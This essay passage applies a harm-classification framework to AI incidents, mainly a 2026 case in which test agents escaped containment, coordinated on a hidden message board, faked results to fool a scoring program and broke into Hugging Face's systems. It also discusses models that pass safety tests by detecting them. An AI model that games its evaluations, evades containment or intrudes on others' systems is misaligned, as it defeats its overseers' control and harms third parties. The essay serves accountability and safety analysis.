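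The email company measured the wrong thing. A regular survey of users would reveal this, and the company could then change what it rewards. The helper has no reason to hide the problem, and the company doesn't need to understand in depth how the helper works.

The other model is deceptive in Grey and Segerie's sense, meaning that its outputs don't match what its internal workings suggest. Suppose it passes 1,000 out of 1,000 safety tests because it detects that each one is a test. It would then pass another 1,000 of the same kind, and its results on a better measure of user well-being would also look fine as long as it could detect that it was being tested. Its developers need tests that it can't distinguish from real use, or some way to inspect its reasoning directly.

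An engineer who learns only that a case is Type 3 therefore doesn't know what to build. The mechanism also affects how long the developer can plausibly remain unaware of the harm. A survey would reveal the email helper's harm within months, while a deceptive model could keep even a careful developer unaware for years, and the case would remain Type 3 during that time.

### Indifference as an amplifier

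Grey and Segerie list willful indifference as a risk amplifier rather than a separate category. Their list of amplifiers also includes race dynamics, accidents, collective action problems and unpredictability. An amplifier makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe, and several can act at once. On this view, X-corp's harm is misalignment, made worse by managers who put profit first.

Treating indifference as an amplifier has some advantages over making it a separate type. Indifference comes in degrees, and it can worsen misuse as easily as misalignment, for instance when a company knows that criminals use its voice-cloning software and doesn't bother to check its customers. The tree would classify the company as Type 4 and the criminals as Type 5, but only if the analyst remembers to run it twice. Critch and Russell partly agree with the amplifier view, since they say unconcerned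 creators make all the earlier types of harm more likely.

But an amplifier is attached to a risk, not to a person. If an investigator concludes that indifference amplified the harm at X-corp, she still has to ask whose indifference it was and when it began, which are the questions in the tree. Grey and Segerie say they sort risks by "causal responsibility", under which an AI system can bear primary responsibility for misalignment. That helps locate the fault, but it uses "responsible" in the sense in which Hart's captain blamed the storms, which can't be called to account.

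It probably makes the most sense to treat indifference as an amplifier of harm when planning research and as a type of harm when deciding who is accountable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran it in an environment designed to keep the models off the open internet, and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

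Some of the AI agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

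This case counts as misalignment when sorted by mechanism. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The specific fault was reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The test's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

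OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They believed that the program would check their methods, but it didn't, and it would have accepted the answers they had.

The theft of one company's code falls well short of societal-scale harm, so the tree can only show how an analyst would classify a larger incident of this kind.

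The first question, whether a unified group is accountable, was hard to answer that week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. An analyst might reasonably have suspected a criminal and guessed Type 5. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own and said so publicly the next day.

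The answer is now yes. OpenAI made the models, chose the test and ran the environment. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, and other companies' software had undiscovered flaws, but neither ExploitGym's designers nor those companies decided to run tens of thousands of agents.

The answer to the second question, about expected impact, depends on what counts as the technology. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff worked with. This looks very much like a lab leak, which Critch and Russell give as an example of Type 2. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public and surely expected to have a major impact.

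Type 2 is a defensible label for the research model alone. But applying it ends the analysis before anyone asks what OpenAI knew about its agents' earlier behaviour, the subject of the public argument. The third question is worth answering either way.

### Who knew what before the break-in

OpenAI's report includes several facts that count against the company. These are the main ones for the third question, whether the creators expected a substantial risk:

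| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of a shared internal service | Responders, who took the service offline |
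| 5–6 July | OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and told the supplier about the flaw | Leaders of incident response, who had not grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered |
| 7 July | The evaluations resumed | The report does not say who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |

The case for Type 4 is that people who could have halted the tests knew that agents had crossed boundaries, and the tests continued. Senator Josh Hawley has made this argument. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called it reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour and sent the company 16 questions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called decisions by OpenAI's leadership reckless. If Hawley means "reckless" in the criminal-law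 sense, he is accusing OpenAI's leaders of Type 4.

The case for Type 3 is that OpenAI fixed what it had found before it restarted, so it presumably expected the fix to work. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The company's call to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests that it was unaware of the break-in, at least. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

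Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Missing a warning points to Type 3, but ignoring one that somebody has read and believed points to Type 4.

The two decisions to continue should be judged separately. On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board and let the run go on without a fix. That decision is the stronger evidence of indifference, though the immediate danger was to OpenAI's own systems, and the staff may have believed the outer boundary would hold. The restart on 7 July led directly to the harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI had made its repairs by then, but the leaders of incident response had apparently not learned what the on-call staff knew about the message board.

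Under the rule suggested earlier, a warning counts if it reached the people with authority to stop the work, or would have reached them if they hadn't arranged to avoid it. By OpenAI's account, this warning stopped before it reached them, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone arranged that. Type 3 therefore fits slightly better for now. If the person who approved the restart had read and believed the 27 June findings, the label should change to Type 4.

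The fourth question is easier. OpenAI did not intend to hurt Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The fifth question therefore doesn't apply.

### What each label would have OpenAI do

If the break-in was bigger than expected, OpenAI misjudged how far a test could reach, and the remedy is to isolate its tests more strictly and perhaps run fewer agents at once. If the break-in was worse than expected, the company needs to detect dangerous behaviour earlier and get the evidence to people who can act on it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

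Willful indifference requires a different remedy, because better information doesn't help people who already have it and carry on. One option is a rule that limits their discretion. In June, the run continued unless somebody decided it had to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

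However, OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule and can drop it. Anyone who thinks the break-in was Type 4 would want an outsider to have some control over the rule. Sam Altman said in September that the company would give third-party evaluators more access, which would help if the evaluators could also see when staff override an alert.

Engineers need technical findings to fix the models, and the most useful ones would have come only from investigating the mechanism, not from applying any of these labels. OpenAI discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, submitted a copy and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that running models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during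 ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

### Other laboratories' agents

Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have reported incidents in 2026 in which AI escaped supposedly isolated test environments and targeted real systems, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Wijk and colleagues write that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also built improvised message boards, citing an incident report on cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

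These incidents have similar mechanisms, but accountability for them may differ because a developer doesn't always run its own tests. When an outside evaluator runs them, the developer knows how the model tends to behave and the evaluator knows the weak points of the environment. Suppose an evaluator leaves an internet connection open by mistake, and the developer has already seen the model look for such openings but hasn't told the evaluator. If the model then escapes, both failures were necessary for the escape. An analyst using the tree would classify the incident as Type 3 for the evaluator, and as Type 4 for the developer if she finds that its managers expected trouble.

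The evaluator needs better checks on its equipment, and the developer should be required to share what it knows. They should also agree in advance on who can stop a test, because otherwise each might assume the other is watching.

All four companies had some warning before July, because they took part in an assessment that METR published in May. According to URIBurner's automated summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the core finding was that agents in February and March "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" for small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission. This finding is too general to prove that anyone expected a particular break-in, but it makes it less plausible that the companies were completely surprised.

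After Hugging Face, it is even harder for laboratories to claim surprise. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. If agents escape a similar test today, the answer to the third question will usually be yes. The case would then be willful indifference or accepted risk under the extra question about reasonable care, depending on the laboratory's precautions.

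CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That precaution required some sacrifice from the company, but it doesn't settle anything about July.

### Is a developer's state of mind too hard to observe?

Classifying harm by expectation and intent requires inferring states of mind, which courts do every day from records and conduct. Critics can object that this is mind-reading, whereas a mechanism leaves physical traces, but mechanisms can be harder to observe than this objection assumes.

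Wijk and colleagues had the raw reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read it all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule that out. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scoring program.

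Still, the investigators knew far more about the agents' reasoning than about that of OpenAI's staff. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the role of the test itself. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text.

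Nearly all independent evidence is therefore about mechanism, while the evidence about who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt only in general terms, writing that the instructions told each agent to use one specific flaw and said that other approaches would fail.

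This is mainly a problem of access, and a forum with legal powers could reduce it. The Senate inquiry that Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September could ask who approved the restart and what that person had read. An analyst without such powers should publish her label with the date and the records she relied on, so that others know when to revise it.

### The agents as actors

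The tree considers only what the creators expected and intended, which leaves out a great deal in this case. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. By contrast, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

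Suppose an analyst did treat the agents as actors with intentions. Under the earlier test, an actor intends a harm if its plan would fail without that harm. The agents' plan required getting into private systems without permission, so they intended at least that intrusion. They didn't work for a government, so the case would be Type 5.

That label would suggest catching and punishing the culprits. OpenAI did lock the research model away, which protected other people but did not hold the model to account in Bovens's sense. A developer could also use the label to blame its software, much as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

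The tree therefore correctly assigns accountability only to people and organisations. The analyst should still record what the AI system did and why, as far as anyone can tell, because a company whose agents make mistakes needs different engineers from one whose agents knowingly break rules.

### Likelihood and severity

The tree also doesn't measure how likely a harm is, beyond whether the creators expected a "substantial" risk. Suppose a company knows about two dangers. One has a 1 in 10 chance of injuring 1,000 people, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring 100 million. The expected number of injuries is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If the company ignores both and both harms happen, they get the same label.

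Sorting by mechanism doesn't supply the missing numbers either, since "misalignment" covers everything from a flattering chatbot to human extinction. Grey and Segerie partly address this by grading severity separately. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows for recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. An analyst could add these grades to either column of the table.

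For accountability, though, leaving out how bad the outcome was can be useful. Forlini points out that a future attack might hit a bank or a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had happened to break into a hospital that July, far more people would have demanded an explanation, but the decision to restart the tests would have been the same, based on the same information. The tree would give it the same type. A regulator deciding which test to inspect next does need the probabilities and has to get them elsewhere.

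### Labels that reward ignorance

The most damaging objection to the tree is that it gives companies a reason to stay uninformed. In the Hugging Face case, the main argument for Type 3 is that a warning didn't reach senior people. A company that saw this argument succeed once might let more of its warnings get lost.

Treating deliberately avoided information as known removes part of the incentive to avoid it. Automatic escalation removes some more, because an alert sent to several teams at once is hard to lose. Neither helps much if employees are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside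 researchers, and that their former colleagues now feel less free to talk. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. But if staff come to believe that raising a concern could get them fired, they will put fewer warnings in writing, and more harm will look unforeseen.

Analysts can add to the problem by punishing candour. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is the decision of 27 June, which the public knows about because OpenAI disclosed it in a 37-page report. If a company that publishes such a report gets a harsher label than a competitor that stays silent, the next company will publish less. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that their findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their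 conclusions.

An analyst can't ignore what a company discloses, but she can record it separately from the type. The type would cover what people knew and did before the harm, and a second entry would cover whether they investigated the harm properly and told the truth about it afterwards. A regulator could then reduce the penalty for a company that was open without pretending that its original decision was better than it was. A company that publishes nothing shouldn't get Type 3 by default. The accurate entry for the third question is "unknown" until someone sees the company's records.

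### Would two analysts reach the same type?

Critch and Russell don't report testing whether people using the tree independently would classify a case the same way. The Hugging Face case suggests they often wouldn't. An analyst who sees the research model as a leaked prototype gets Type 2, one who believes OpenAI trusted its repairs gets Type 3, and one who stresses the decision of 27 June gets Type 4.

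A test would be cheap. Two analysts could classify the same 50 cases from the same documents without talking to each other. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. If each used Type 3 for half the cases and Type 4 for the other half, they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.4 is too low to justify basing a fine on one analyst's label.

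The same test should cover mechanism, because a reader could also call the Hugging Face break-in a security accident or blame competitive pressure to test quickly. The test would be more informative if the analysts recorded their answer to every question, not only the final type. Two analysts who disagree about how to classify the break-in may accept the same dates and documents, and differ only on whether a warning to the on-call staff counts as a warning to OpenAI.
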